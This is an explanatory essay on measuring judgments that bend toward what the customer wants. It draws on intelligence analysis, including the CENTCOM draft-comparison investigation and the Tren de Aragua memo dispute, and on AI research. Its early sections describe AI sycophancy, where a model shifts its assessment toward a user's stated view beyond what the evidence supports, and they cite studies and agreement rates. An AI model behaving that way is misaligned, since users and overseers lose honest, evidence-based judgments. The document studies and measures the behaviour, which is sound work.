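# Detecting judgments that bend toward the customer when the right answer is unknown

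## What it means for a judgment to bend toward the customer

Commanders and policymakers ask intelligence analysts, and increasingly AI models, for judgments on questions that nobody can settle at the time. For example, a country that trains another country's troops wants to know whether those troops are getting better. The field reports are mixed. Desertions are down, but ammunition keeps going missing, and one unit held a checkpoint last month while another walked away from one. There is also no agreed measure of "better". The person who asks usually has a stake in the answer, and the analyst or model may lean toward what that person hopes to hear. That lean is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer.

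A very small edit can bend a judgment toward the customer. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls a morning in Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior CIA analyst. A general who was due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at her laptop and deleted "minimal" from "minimal progress". He also removed a graph of rising attacks. She printed the result. This is one participant's twenty-year-old memory, in an article sharply critical of the present administration, but the edit she describes is instructive because there may well have been some progress, so the new wording was not plainly false.

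An AI model can shade its judgment in the same way when the user is the only person involved. Suppose an adviser pastes in the field reports and mentions that she has spent a year with this army and thinks it has started to improve. The model answers that the reports contain clear signs of improvement. When a colleague pastes in the same reports and remarks that the programme looks like a waste of money, the model answers that the gains are limited and fragile.

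The customer is the person or body a judgment is for, such as the general, a policymaker or the user of an AI model. Ground truth is an independently known correct answer that the judgment could be scored against, and the partner-army question has none. Politicization occurs when the preferences of policymakers, managers or the analysts themselves, rather than the evidence, shape intelligence analysis. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to move its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want, further than the evidence supports. Researchers also use the word for flattery, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes the two. In sycophantic agreement, the model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, so its judgment changes. In sycophantic praise, it only compliments the user.

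### The same evidence, a different customer

A judgment bends toward the customer if, with the same evidence, it would have been different had the customer wanted something else. Write the judgment as J(E, P), where E is the evidence and P is the customer's preference. The bend is then

J(E, P1) − J(E, P2)

with E held fixed and only the preference changed. If an analyst would put the chance that the army is improving at 70 percent for a general who wants good news, and at 45 percent for one who wants grounds to withdraw, the bend is 25 percentage points. If she would write the same figure for both, it is zero. It can also be negative, when an analyst or a model reflexively contradicts whoever is asking, and that too is a judgment that depends on the customer.

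In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) reach the same definition for AI models. They define sycophancy causally: an answer is sycophantic if the model would have answered differently had the user leaned the other way and the content stayed the same. On their account, a model that changes its answer because the user supplied a new argument is behaving sensibly, but one that changes it only because the user sounded more certain is responding to social pressure.

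The two inputs are sometimes hard to separate. When the adviser says that the army has turned a corner, she reveals what she would like to hear, but she also gives some evidence, since she was there. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives a user's assertion too much weight relative to the evidence behind it. Giving the assertion some weight may be right, which is why the definition of sycophancy above includes the words "beyond what the evidence supports".

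*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim when the context calls for correction or qualification. The paper holds that measuring sycophancy requires ground truth about each claim, because agreeing with a user who is correct is simply helpful. Its grading system therefore labels the claim first, as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on, and then assesses the model's response. For a wrong date or a misquoted dosage, this seems better than a definition that does without ground truth. It is harder to apply to the partner army, because whoever assigns the label has to judge how well the evidence supports the claim. That is the judgment in dispute, and the person making it may also have a customer.

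### Bent is not the same as wrong

Suppose the army really is improving, but the reports are patchy. An analyst who would otherwise have written "no change" writes "improving" because the general wants that answer. Her judgment is correct even though it bent toward the general. Her colleague ignores the general, reads the same reports carefully and reaches an independent judgment of "no change", which is wrong.

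An examiner who can obtain both judgments can measure the bend without knowing the correct answer, T. The error of the first judgment is J(E, P1) − T, and the error of the second is J(E, P2) − T. Subtracting one from the other cancels T and leaves the bend. Bhalla and Gligorić rely on this when they test models on moral dilemmas and contested debate questions, for which no correct answer exists.

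A large bend does imply error. If two answers are 25 points apart, at least one must be off by 12.5 points or more, whatever the correct figure is, though we can't tell which one from the difference alone. We can't infer anything about accuracy from a bend of zero, because a model that answered "no improvement" to every customer, whatever the reports contained, would also score zero.

There is some evidence that bent answers are often right. In SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, a challenger disputes the model's first reply to mathematical and medical questions with known answers. The examiners record whether the model switches from wrong to right ("progressive") or from right to wrong ("regressive"). According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), the overall rate of switching was near 58 percent, and progressive switches outnumbered regressive ones. But *FIGS* (2026) notes that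 the challenges range from bare contradiction to an argument with a fabricated citation, and that SycEval gives the same label to a model that yields without new evidence and one that corrects itself after a valid objection. So a switch to the right answer doesn't show whether the model was deferring to the challenger or learning from the objection.

### The American standard

US law makes independence a separate requirement for intelligence analysis. Section 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, now codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and "independent of political considerations". That person must also ensure that it is based on all available sources and follows proper analytic method.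 The director's office, ODNI, turned these requirements into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to its page *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI first established the standards in 2007 and approved them again in 2015 and 2023.

The passage on independence in that directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate for a particular audience, agenda or policy view. It adds that "the force of preference for a particular policy" must not influence their judgments. In the notation above, P should make no difference. Accuracy is a separate requirement, one of the directive's nine standards of analytic craft, which calls for the most accurate judgment that the available information allows, and an analyst can meet either requirement while failing the other.

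ODNI wrote these rules for people. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence office has since asked, as an open research question, how to verify that a large language model meets the same standard of independence when analysts use it to summarise intelligence.

### What a customer may properly change

Customers can still legitimately influence an analysis. They choose the question, often hold evidence that the analyst lacks, and may send an assessment back for another look. ODNI's directive requires analysis to be relevant to its customers. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, whom Curlee cites, compares the boundary between policy and intelligence to a semipermeable membrane. In his account, questions and information cross freely, but problems arise when a policymaker tries to bend the conclusion or an analyst argues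 for a policy.

A judgment has bent only when the answer follows the customer's wishes while the question and the evidence, E, stay the same. If a commander hands over new reports, E changes, and it is appropriate for the analyst to revise the judgment in response. If the commander asks whether the army can hold one province when the analyst had been assessing the whole country, the question has changed, so the two answers aren't comparable.

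Real requests are rarely this easy to classify. In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The finding undercut the legal basis for a deportation policy, and Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, asked the council to "rethink" it. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges that the request could have been innocent, since a month had passed and officials had interviewed more detained migrants. It explains that asking analysts to revisit an old conclusion is normal, but pressing them for a particular outcome is not. Such pressure may be overt, as when a superior dictates the conclusion,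 or implied, as when he mocks an analyst for missing something obvious or leaves her out of a meeting.

### Effect, channel and intention

Asking whether a judgment was politicized combines three questions: whether the judgment moved (the effect), how it was moved (the channel), and whether anyone meant to move it (the intention). The channel could be an edit, an email, a hint about promotion, or a training process. In Baghdad, the effect was a missing adjective and a missing graph, and the channel was the general's own editing. We can only infer his intention. He may have wanted to please the president, or he may honestly have thought "minimal" was unfair to the troops.

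The Venezuelan case is almost the reverse, with evidence of intention but little effect on the central judgment. According to CSIS's account of the leaks, Kent wrote in a later email that the assessment needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". If the quotation is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence of intention, but an ODNI spokesperson called the press story false and fabricated. The version that the council published on April 7 generally reaffirmed its first conclusion, with what Reuters described as more context and nuance, so the effect on the central judgment was close to nil. Curlee argues that the real effect came later, because the director removed the council's acting chair and other analysts took a lesson from it. If she is right, the bend should appear in what those analysts wrote next.

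A judgment can also bend without an order. In one of Lowenthal's types of politicization, as War on the Rocks lists them, an analyst gets repeated negative reactions to her conclusions and adjusts later ones to avoid more. She may not notice that she is doing it. Curlee thinks this indirect kind is probably the hardest to prove, because the people who bend can tell themselves that they were merely persuaded. In cherry-picking, another type on the list, the policymaker selects the assessment he likes from several. This is not bending in the sense used here, because each assessment may be independent.

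In AI models, the most commonly suspected cause is preference training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people called raters compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Since raters cannot judge every answer, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this procedure formally. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement, and the finished model may defer to its users although no one at the company wanted that.

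Researchers disagree about how much training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between pairs of answers and found a weak preference for the more agreeable answer. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

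The opinion test is the closest to questions without an answer key, and in it the later training stages seem to contribute somewhat more to deference. The user describes his beliefs, and the model picks one of two positions. Models agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time after the first stage of training, 80 to 92 percent after fine-tuning, and 92 to 94 percent at the end. Most of OLMo 3's increase after fine-tuning came in a stage that follows preference training and rewards verifiably correct answers. The three models tested have only three to eight billion parameters, so the results don't establish where deference comes from in far larger commercial models, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a deferential model learned it from raters.

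### One history, many runs

Analysts write an assessment once, for the customer they have. If the general wanted to hear of progress, J(E, P1) exists, but J(E, P2), the assessment they would have written for a general who wanted to hear something else, does not. Anyone who suspects a bend has to infer the second assessment from the evidence left by the first. The Pentagon's inspector general faced this task when analysts complained about US Central Command's reporting on the war against the Islamic State. An agency could, in principle, give the same file to two groups of analysts and tell each group that its customer hoped for a different answer, but that would measure how such analysts behave in general and would not show whether the suspect assessment was bent.

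A model can produce both judgments needed for the comparison. In a user-view test, an examiner keeps the reports fixed, changes the sentence in which the user states a view, and runs the model again. One run of each version is not enough because, as Air University points out, identical inputs can yield different outputs. For a model, J(E, P) is therefore a spread of answers, and the bend is a difference between averages over many runs. The typed sentence also captures little of a real customer, who has a history and a temper.

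Repeated runs of a machine are good evidence of an effect on its judgment but poor evidence of anything else. In an intelligence agency, the effect has to be reconstructed, but drafts, emails and people's memories can expose a channel and sometimes even an intention.

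## Comparing first drafts with published versions

Draft comparison means counting and classifying the changes between an analyst's first draft and the published version. An intelligence agency cannot rerun an analyst to get a second judgment, but it often keeps the first draft, which can partly substitute for one because it shows what she wrote before her superiors edited it. If reviewers are pushing assessments toward what the customer hopes to hear, their changes should tend in that direction, and an examiner can count them without knowing which version is more accurate.

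The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) made such a count at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Its *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes the method in enough detail to show how to use it and where it fails.

### The complaint

In 2014 Central Command began a campaign against the Islamic State (ISIL) and took on the training of Iraqi forces. In May 2015 one of its intelligence staff complained that senior intelligence leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which the Iraqis were performing well and ISIL was struggling. He said they did this through many small and large changes every day. A second complainant made similar accusations. The investigation concerned three officials: Major General Steven Grove, the director of intelligence; his deputy, Gregory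 Ryckman; and William Rizzio, who reviewed analysts' work before it reached the other two. All three denied the accusations, as did General Lloyd Austin, the commander and main customer, who said that "rosying up" intelligence would not help him win.

Some of the edits the analysts complained about were real. DoD OIG found a draft in which a reviewer had changed "flee" to "leave", and another in which "slow progress" by Iraqi forces had become "deliberate progress". One draft said Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, but the published version said they had "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods".

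Other witnesses explained these edits differently, saying the leaders wanted language that was less emotional and used terms from military doctrine, which their readers would recognise. Either explanation could account for "leave". The investigators found no written list of banned words, and some of the supposedly banned words appeared in published products.

Analysts are likely to remember the edits that annoyed them, so a few remembered edits can't settle the matter. The first complainant had no examples to offer and said the narrative was visible only in the combined result of nine months of editing. Testing such a claim requires counting edits in products that neither side chose.

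### Drawing the sample and counting the edits

The investigators first listed all 1,301 issues, from May 2014 to September 2015, of the four product types that the witnesses had complained about. Three came out almost daily: a written intelligence summary, a slide called First Look, and a Commander's Daily Update on a single topic. The fourth, the ISIL Assessment Tool, was a structured monthly rating of ISIL's capability.

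From these they drew a stratified random sample of 140, sampling each type separately so that none could be left out by chance. They took 43 of 428 summaries, 35 of 412 First Looks, 42 of 423 daily updates and 20 of 38 assessment tools. They also divided the sample into five periods that began with events in the dispute, such as Grove's arrival and the fall of Mosul in June 2014, or the changes to the production process that October.

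Next they searched computer drives and emails for earlier versions of each product and found 3,442 drafts. They could not rebuild the full editing history because file names were patchy and the records had gaps. For 137 products they found both a first and a final version and compared the two, so an edit that one reviewer made and another reversed would not appear in the comparison.

They first rated each version's overall tone as positive, neutral or negative about ISIL, did the same for Iraqi forces, and noted whether either rating changed between versions. Then they recorded whether each edit made either side look stronger or weaker.

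When counting changes, the team ignored grammar, spelling, formatting and clarifications such as spelling out an acronym. It included deletions. It counted several distinct changes in a paragraph separately, but an extensive rewrite of the paragraph as one change. A change to a sentence's subject, verb or object counted as affecting tone only if it conveyed a different end state, such as more casualties or more territory. Read literally, that last rule would score a change from "flee" to "leave" as neutral, since the soldiers are gone either way. If the team applied it that way, the count missed some of the softening that the analysts had complained about.

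A senior investigator then checked every result against both versions. Where he disagreed, he and an intelligence specialist on the team settled the difference together. This happened in 23 of the 137 products, or 17 percent. That rate may make the method look more reliable than it is, because 70 of the products had no countable changes and probably gave the readers little to disagree about. If all 23 disagreements were among the other 67, the readers differed on about a third of the products with countable changes. The second reader was also checking an existing answer, which may have made him more likely to agree. Having two readers score independently, without knowing which version came first, would better measure how much the result depends on the reader.

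### What the editors changed

The 67 edited products contained 223 changes. Of these, 163 did not affect tone, and the other 60 were spread across 32 products. The table shows the two measurements by period, and the first number in each pair is for the direction that was rosier for Central Command.

| | May 2014 | Jun–Sep 2014 | Oct 2014–Jan 2015 | Feb–May 2015 | Jun–Sep 2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
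| Products sampled | 17 | 28 | 29 | 33 | 33 | 140 |
| Edits making ISIL weaker / stronger | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 10 / 4 | 7 / 6 | 12 / 3 | 30 / 15 |
| Edits making Iraqi forces stronger / weaker | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 7 / 8 |
| Overall tone more negative / more positive for ISIL | 0 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 9 |
| Overall tone more positive / more negative for Iraqi forces | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 6 |

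Edits about ISIL went in the alleged direction by two to one. Edits about Iraqi forces split almost evenly, although most of the softening that witnesses described was about the Iraqis. The overall tone on ISIL moved in the direction opposite to the one alleged, with nine products becoming more positive about ISIL and five more negative.

The two ISIL results can both be true. Most edits were too small to change a document's category, so a document could lose several alarming phrases and still be rated "negative". The overall rating may also have reflected new paragraphs, which the edit count excluded.

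DoD OIG cited the shift in overall tone as evidence against distortion, but most of that shift came before October 2014. Before then, six products became more positive about ISIL and one became more negative. From October on, three became more positive and four more negative. The first complainant said the leaders' close editorial control began in early October, so the shift mostly came before the control he described. From then on, edits that made ISIL look weaker outnumbered those that made it look stronger by 29 to 13. The shift is more relevant to the second complainant's claim that the rewriting had gone on since July. The numbers are small for testing either claim, but they show how a total can mix months with the alleged pressure and months without it.

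### Thirty against fifteen

The difference between 30 and 15 could reflect a real lean or chance in the sampling. DoD OIG tested its results at a 90 percent confidence level and found no significant difference over the whole period.

A simple check gives a different answer. The calculation below is not the inspector general's and uses only the published totals. Suppose the reviewers had no lean, so that each edit affecting ISIL's image was as likely to make it look stronger as weaker. The 45 edits are then like 45 tosses of a fair coin, and a sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction:

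p = 2 × [C(45,30) + C(45,31) + … + C(45,45)] / 2^45 ≈ 0.04

Here C(45,30) is the number of ways to choose 30 edits out of 45. A 90 percent confidence level corresponds to a threshold of 0.10, so the lean is significant on this test. This test and the official one also give different results elsewhere.

| Comparison | Split | Sign test, two-sided p | DoD OIG's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIL edits, whole period | 30 weaker, 15 stronger | 0.04 | Not significant at 90 percent |
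| ISIL edits, Oct 2014–Jan 2015 | 10 weaker, 4 stronger | 0.18 | Significant only at 87 percent |
| ISIL edits, Jun–Sep 2015 | 12 weaker, 3 stronger | 0.04 | Significant only at 50 percent |
| Overall ISIL tone, whole period | 9 more positive, 5 more negative | 0.42 | Significant at 90 percent |

The third row is the most puzzling. A 12 to 3 split is more lopsided than a 10 to 4 split and includes slightly more edits, yet the official test gave it far less confidence. The test must have used something besides the raw counts.

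The published description doesn't give a formula, so what follows is an inference. DoD OIG describes comparing the average number of changes in each direction, and one footnote mentions the frequency of each product type and of unchanged products. This suggests a test based on products, with each type weighted by how common it was.

On this reading, the first source of disagreement is clustering. The sign test assumes that every edit is a separate decision, but the 60 tone-changing edits came from only 32 products. A reviewer who finds a draft too alarmist may soften three sentences in it, and those three edits reflect one opinion about one document. In an extreme case, the 45 ISIL edits might have come from 15 products, with three edits in each, all pointing the same way. Ten products would then lean one way and five the other. That is the same two-to-one ratio, but a sign test on 15 products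 gives a p of 0.30, which is much weaker evidence.

Weighting is the other likely source of the odd result for the summer of 2015. The investigators sampled more than half of the assessment tools but only about a tenth of everything else. Each sampled tool stands for about two published ones, while each sampled First Look stands for nearly twelve. To estimate the lean across all 1,301 products, an edit in a First Look has to count about six times as much as one in an assessment tool. If many of the edits that made ISIL look weaker were in the tools, the raw count of 30 to 15 exaggerates the lean. Clustering and weighting could each explain the result, but the published tables don't break the edits down by product or by type, so outsiders can't tell which did.

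The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation. For the complainants' question, the product is a better unit than the edit, because reviewers judged each draft as a whole. For each product, an examiner can subtract the number of edits in one direction from the number in the other, weight these differences by product type, and test whether their average is zero. The average should include products without edits, since reviewers left those drafts unchanged. The sign test on 45 edits probably overstates the evidence, and its p-value of 0.04 does not prove that the inspector general was wrong.

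Counting products, however, leaves fewer observations and so less statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real lean. Power can be low even when every edit counts as independent, as with the edits about Iraqi forces. If reviewers truly favoured the Iraqis two to one, a sign test on fifteen edits would reach the 90 percent level only about one time in five. A fair editor would tend to produce the near-even split of seven and eight, but a moderately biased one could have produced it too.

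DoD OIG justified its sample size by saying that 140 products gave a 90 percent confidence level. That confidence level limits false alarms but doesn't show how large a lean the sample could miss. To work that out, an examiner has to decide beforehand how small a lean would matter and estimate how many products will contain a relevant edit. Fewer than one in four of the Central Command products did.

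The confidence levels are also easy to misread. For the autumn of 2014, the investigators wrote that they were 87 percent confident the difference was real, with a 13 percent risk that it was due to chance. The 13 percent is actually the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no lean. The probability that a lean existed also depends on the investigators' other evidence, such as what witnesses had told them.

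### Who made the change, and why

Comparing drafts with published versions mainly tests for an effect. To find the channel and the intention, the examiner needs to know who made each change and why. Central Command's records of both were poor.

Investigators could identify the person responsible, or at least the level of review, for only nine of the 32 products with tone-changing edits. They traced five to Rizzio, two to Ryckman, one to either Grove or Ryckman, and one to a leader in the division that covered Iraq. In the other 23, one of the accused officials, a middle manager, or an analyst who had second thoughts could have made the edits.

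The investigators found a reason for the changes in only one of the 32 products. Ryckman had removed a statement about Iraqi forces' control of a city, noting on the draft that it had appeared in earlier products and was out of date. That edit made the Iraqi forces look weaker, the opposite of the alleged bias. For the other 31, the investigators could not find a reason in the drafts, the emails attached to them, or the roughly two million other emails they searched from the command.

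The working routine helps to explain the gaps. Rizzio might arrive at three in the morning, after the analyst who drafted a slide had gone home, and review it in time to reach Grove by half past four. Reviewers commented by phone, by video or in person as well as in writing. Analysts often discovered the changes only when they saw the published product. An agency that wants to be able to investigate itself later could require reviewers to save each version under their own name, with a line explaining any substantive change.

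### What a comparison leaves out

The investigators reasonably excluded whole paragraphs and slides that reviewers had added after the first draft, because they couldn't tell whether an addition reflected new intelligence (a change in E, in the earlier notation) or a changed view of the old. But this rule counts the deletion of a bad report and misses the addition of two paragraphs of good news, though both make an assessment more optimistic. New intelligence can also lead a reviewer to reword an existing sentence, and the count includes those changes. A better procedure would check the date of the source behind each addition and each altered sentence, and exclude only those that rest on reports newer than the draft.

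The sample also came entirely from published products, so it excluded the drafts that reviewers sometimes withdrew from production, which had no final version to compare. Some witnesses alleged that the leaders demanded more proof for bad news than for good. Such a rule could keep a gloomy assessment from being published, or delay it until it no longer mattered, without any change to its text. To detect this, an examiner would have to start with the drafts analysts submitted and compare how often, and how quickly, the gloomy and hopeful ones were published.

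The most serious gap in this comparison is that it misses self-censorship before the first draft. DoD OIG concluded that some analysts censored themselves and did not try to submit assessments they thought would conflict with their leaders' narrative. One senior intelligence officer said some analysts had begun "sidestepping" details because they "had been beaten up so badly during the first 6 months". A division leader described taking criticism from a three-star general and then wondering whether to "re-approach how we're saying it".

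If D is the first draft, the whole bend has two parts:

J(E, P1) − J(E, P2) = [J(E, P1) − D] + [D − J(E, P2)]

Comparing drafts with published versions measures only the first bracket, what reviewers changed, and misses the second, what the analyst had already changed in her head. The analyst in the earlier example gave a figure of 70 percent to the general who wanted good news and 45 percent to the other. If her draft for the first general said 65 percent and her reviewer raised it to 70, the comparison would show only five points of the 25-point bend. Once she had learned to write 70 in the draft herself, the comparison would show none of the bend.

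This makes a fall in editing hard to interpret. Fewer edits might mean that reviewers have stopped interfering, or that they no longer need to. A partial remedy is to start the comparison before a new director arrives and track how the first drafts change over time. If the drafts grow more hopeful while the incoming reports do not, analysts may be bending their judgments before review. Central Command's sample could not show this because it began in May 2014, the month Ryckman arrived, and so contained almost nothing from the earlier leadership.

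### Reading a positive or a null result

A clear positive result would be a lean in the customer's favour that remains significant when the examiner counts products and weights them properly. It would show that review moved the text in that direction more often than chance can easily explain, but it would not by itself show that the published version was less faithful to the evidence, because the first draft may have been wrong. If analysts overstate bad news, careful reviewers who correct them will make more changes in the customer's favour than against it, even if they don't care what the customer wants.

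Further comparisons can separate these explanations. If reviewers prefer "leave" to "flee" because doctrine favours neutral verbs, they should make the same change when ISIL's fighters run away. If they dislike alarming prose, they should tone it down just as often on subjects where the commander has no stake. A bias that appears only where the customer's success is in question is much harder to explain as a matter of style. Even that pattern wouldn't prove that the bias was deliberate, since a reviewer may sincerely trust the officers working with the Iraqis more than the intelligence reports.

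The actual result was closer to a null, and people soon drew stronger conclusions from it than it supported. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, his testimony to Congress as acting inspector general, Fine (2017) called the sample's results "mixed" and said that the larger number of edits making ISIL look weaker may have contributed to analysts' belief in distortion. His overall conclusion, based on interviews and documents as well as the sample, was that the investigation "did not find systematic or intentional distortion". A House task force that examined the same command reached a different conclusion.

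The House Armed Services Committee hearing printed as *Department of Defense Inspector General Report* (2017) shows how easily people can treat not finding a problem as showing that there was none. Major General Mark Quantock, by then Central Command's director of intelligence, told the members that "we did not have an intelligence integrity issue" and that this was exactly what the inspector general had found. The chairwoman, Vicky Hartzler, had earlier asked Fine which side had carried the burden of proof. He answered that his office had applied none and had simply looked at what the evidence showed. That may be a fair description of the investigation as a whole, but a significance test does have a burden of proof built into it. It assumes that the editing was even-handed unless the data contradict that strongly enough, which they rarely will when there are few relevant edits.

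A null result is more useful when the examiner reports the range of bias it can't rule out. Seven of the fifteen edits about Iraqi forces made them look stronger. Even if every edit was independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 21 to 73 percent. The count therefore makes it unlikely that reviewers made the Iraqi army look stronger in nine edits out of ten, but it doesn't rule out a rate of two out of three. It also doesn't measure what analysts had already left out of their drafts.

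## Reading the emails and comments behind an assessment

DoD OIG could usually tell that a sentence in a Central Command draft had changed, but not who had changed it or why. An examiner looks for those answers in the coordination record, which consists of the emails, comments, concurrences and dissents written as an assessment passes between offices. An AI model produces no comparable record, except perhaps its reasoning trace.

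A full record begins with the request for the assessment, which shows who the customer is and what he asked. It also contains the successive drafts with reviewers' comments, and each agency's formal agreement or dissent. The emails about these documents are often the most revealing part, because people explain themselves more freely in an email than in a margin comment. Conversations are mostly missing, so the record shows much less of collaboration than of coordination. Fine distinguished the two when he told Congress that coordination is a command's official concurrence in another organisation's product, while in collaboration analysts discuss the evidence among themselves.

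### Building a timeline

The examiner sorts the emails and comments by date and adds the outside events that gave the customer a stake, such as a speech, a lawsuit or a leak. For each email or comment, she asks who wanted what, what reason they gave, and what changed afterwards.

The reason given in an email or comment may be the evidence ("a new report contradicts this"), the wording ("that isn't the doctrinal term") or the customer's interests ("this will embarrass us"). In the earlier notation, the new report concerns E and the embarrassment concerns P.

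People can also object for one reason and give a more respectable one. One check is whether offices with less at stake raised the same objection. Some witnesses claimed that Central Command had tried to delay an article for the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence report, until General Austin had finished testifying to Congress. DoD OIG judged the command's objections reasonable, partly because the Joint Staff and other intelligence agencies had similar concerns about the article.

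The examiner needs dated drafts to find out what changed after a request. Even then, the change may have another cause, such as a report that arrived in between.

### The memo on Tren de Aragua

The 2025 dispute over Venezuela and the gang Tren de Aragua left an unusually explicit record, which became public through leaks. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported on the emails for the New York Times that May, relying on people who had been briefed on them. A source read one email to Reuters, which confirmed it with a second source, for the story NDTV published as *Why An Email By US Intel Chief's Aide On Venezuelan Gang* (2025). The table combines these accounts with the CSIS timeline. Joe Kent was acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, and Michael Collins was acting head of the National Intelligence Council.

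| Date in 2025 | What happened | Stated ground or result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | The council completes its first assessment | It finds that Venezuela's government does not control the gang |
| 15 March | President Trump invokes the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members | He declares that the gang acts at the Venezuelan government's direction |
| 20 March | The New York Times reveals the council's finding | The Justice Department opens a leak investigation the next day |
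| 24 March | Kent asks the council to "rethink" and wants a new assessment that week | It should reflect "basic common sense"; Collins agrees to start work |
| 3 April | Kent asks for rewriting and more analytic work | He wants to stop the document being used against Gabbard or Trump |
| 3–4 April | Kent and Collins exchange proposed edits | Collins accepts some |
| 7 April | The council issues its second memo | It again finds that the government is not directing the gang |
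| 5 May | Gabbard's office releases a redacted copy | It does so under a freedom of information request |
| Mid-May | Gabbard removes Collins and his deputy | Her office accuses them of politicising intelligence |

This is good evidence of a channel for influence, because Kent worked for the director to whom the council reports and sent his requests to the man in charge of the assessment. There is also evidence of a motive, both in the email of 3 April and from two people who told Reuters that Kent had written that Gabbard needed to be "protected" in the rewriting.

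The council still contradicted Trump's proclamation. In its April memo, quoted in FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument* (2025), the council wrote that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It noted that Venezuelan forces had fought and arrested gang members, and reasoned that American agencies would probably have picked up messages or payments if the government were giving orders.

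### Pressure or a refresh

On one reading, Kent was pressing the council to reverse a finding that had embarrassed the president. He attached the newspaper article to his first email, set a short deadline and described the answer he expected. He also asked how any agency could have concluded that Venezuela "doesn't support and did not orchestrate" the gang's activities. The reason he gave was partly political, although he wrote, "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not."

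On the other reading, he wanted an update that included the newer interviews with detained migrants. His defenders told Savage and colleagues that he was trying to show more of what the agencies knew. An official in Gabbard's office made the related argument to FactCheck.org that the FBI's information was the most reliable because it came from operations against the gang inside the United States, while the foreign intelligence agencies had put few resources into the subject before Trump took office.

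Some details fit the milder reading better. In his first email Kent allowed that Venezuela might not be "specifically tasking or enabling" the gang. On 3 April he proposed to "come out and say" that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and then to explain what the agencies knew about their relationship with the government. He was asking for a different emphasis, which would not have required the council to find that Venezuela was giving orders. He was reportedly happy with the final memo and ordered its declassification, which would be odd if he had wanted a reversal and knew he had not got one.

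The claim of new evidence is harder to support from what has leaked. In the passages that reporters quote, Kent appeals to common sense and to President Biden's border policy, not to any specific interview. The FBI had already dissented in part from the February assessment, relying on information that the other agencies did not find credible. In the April memo, the FBI's analysts based their dissent on reporting "as of February 2024". If that date is right, the reporting was already a year old when the council wrote its first version. Kent may have had other, newer interviews in mind, and the people who described the emails may have left out passages that helped him. Judging by the published excerpts, though, pressure for a more convenient document is the better explanation, even if Kent also believed that the analysts had missed something.

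Gabbard's office denied Reuters' account and blamed the "deep state" for it. Warner (2025), in *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent*, wrote that the Senate Intelligence Committee had received copies of the emails on 21 May, and that they showed Kent trying to manipulate intelligence. Warner's interpretation is weak evidence here because he is the committee's senior Democrat and opposed Kent's appointment. The committee's receipt of the emails is more useful because members of both parties could then check the quotations against them.

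It is still unclear how the edits changed the memo. Reuters' sources said that Collins had held firm, while Savage and colleagues reported that he had agreed to some changes. Both accounts can be true if Collins accepted additions about the background and kept the main judgment. Kent wanted more about sanctuary, and the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) opens by noting that the gang's leaders have "broadly benefitted from various permissive conditions" in the country. He also wanted more about border policy, and the council listed migrants' perceptions of American enforcement among the reasons for higher migration. These passages may be concessions to Kent, or the council may have written them in February, before anyone asked for them. The public knows the February text only from press reports, and CSIS notes that it is unclear which draft Kent was complaining about on 3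 April.

### A ceiling on enemy strength

Fifty-eight years earlier, another set of messages had linked a customer's worries to a particular number. *CIA and the Vietnam policymakers* (Ford, 1998), the agency's own published history, describes how American intelligence tried to agree on the size of the enemy's forces in South Vietnam. Harold Ford had worked on Vietnam for the CIA, which was one side in the dispute, so his verdict that its estimates were better is not neutral, but he quotes the cables at length.

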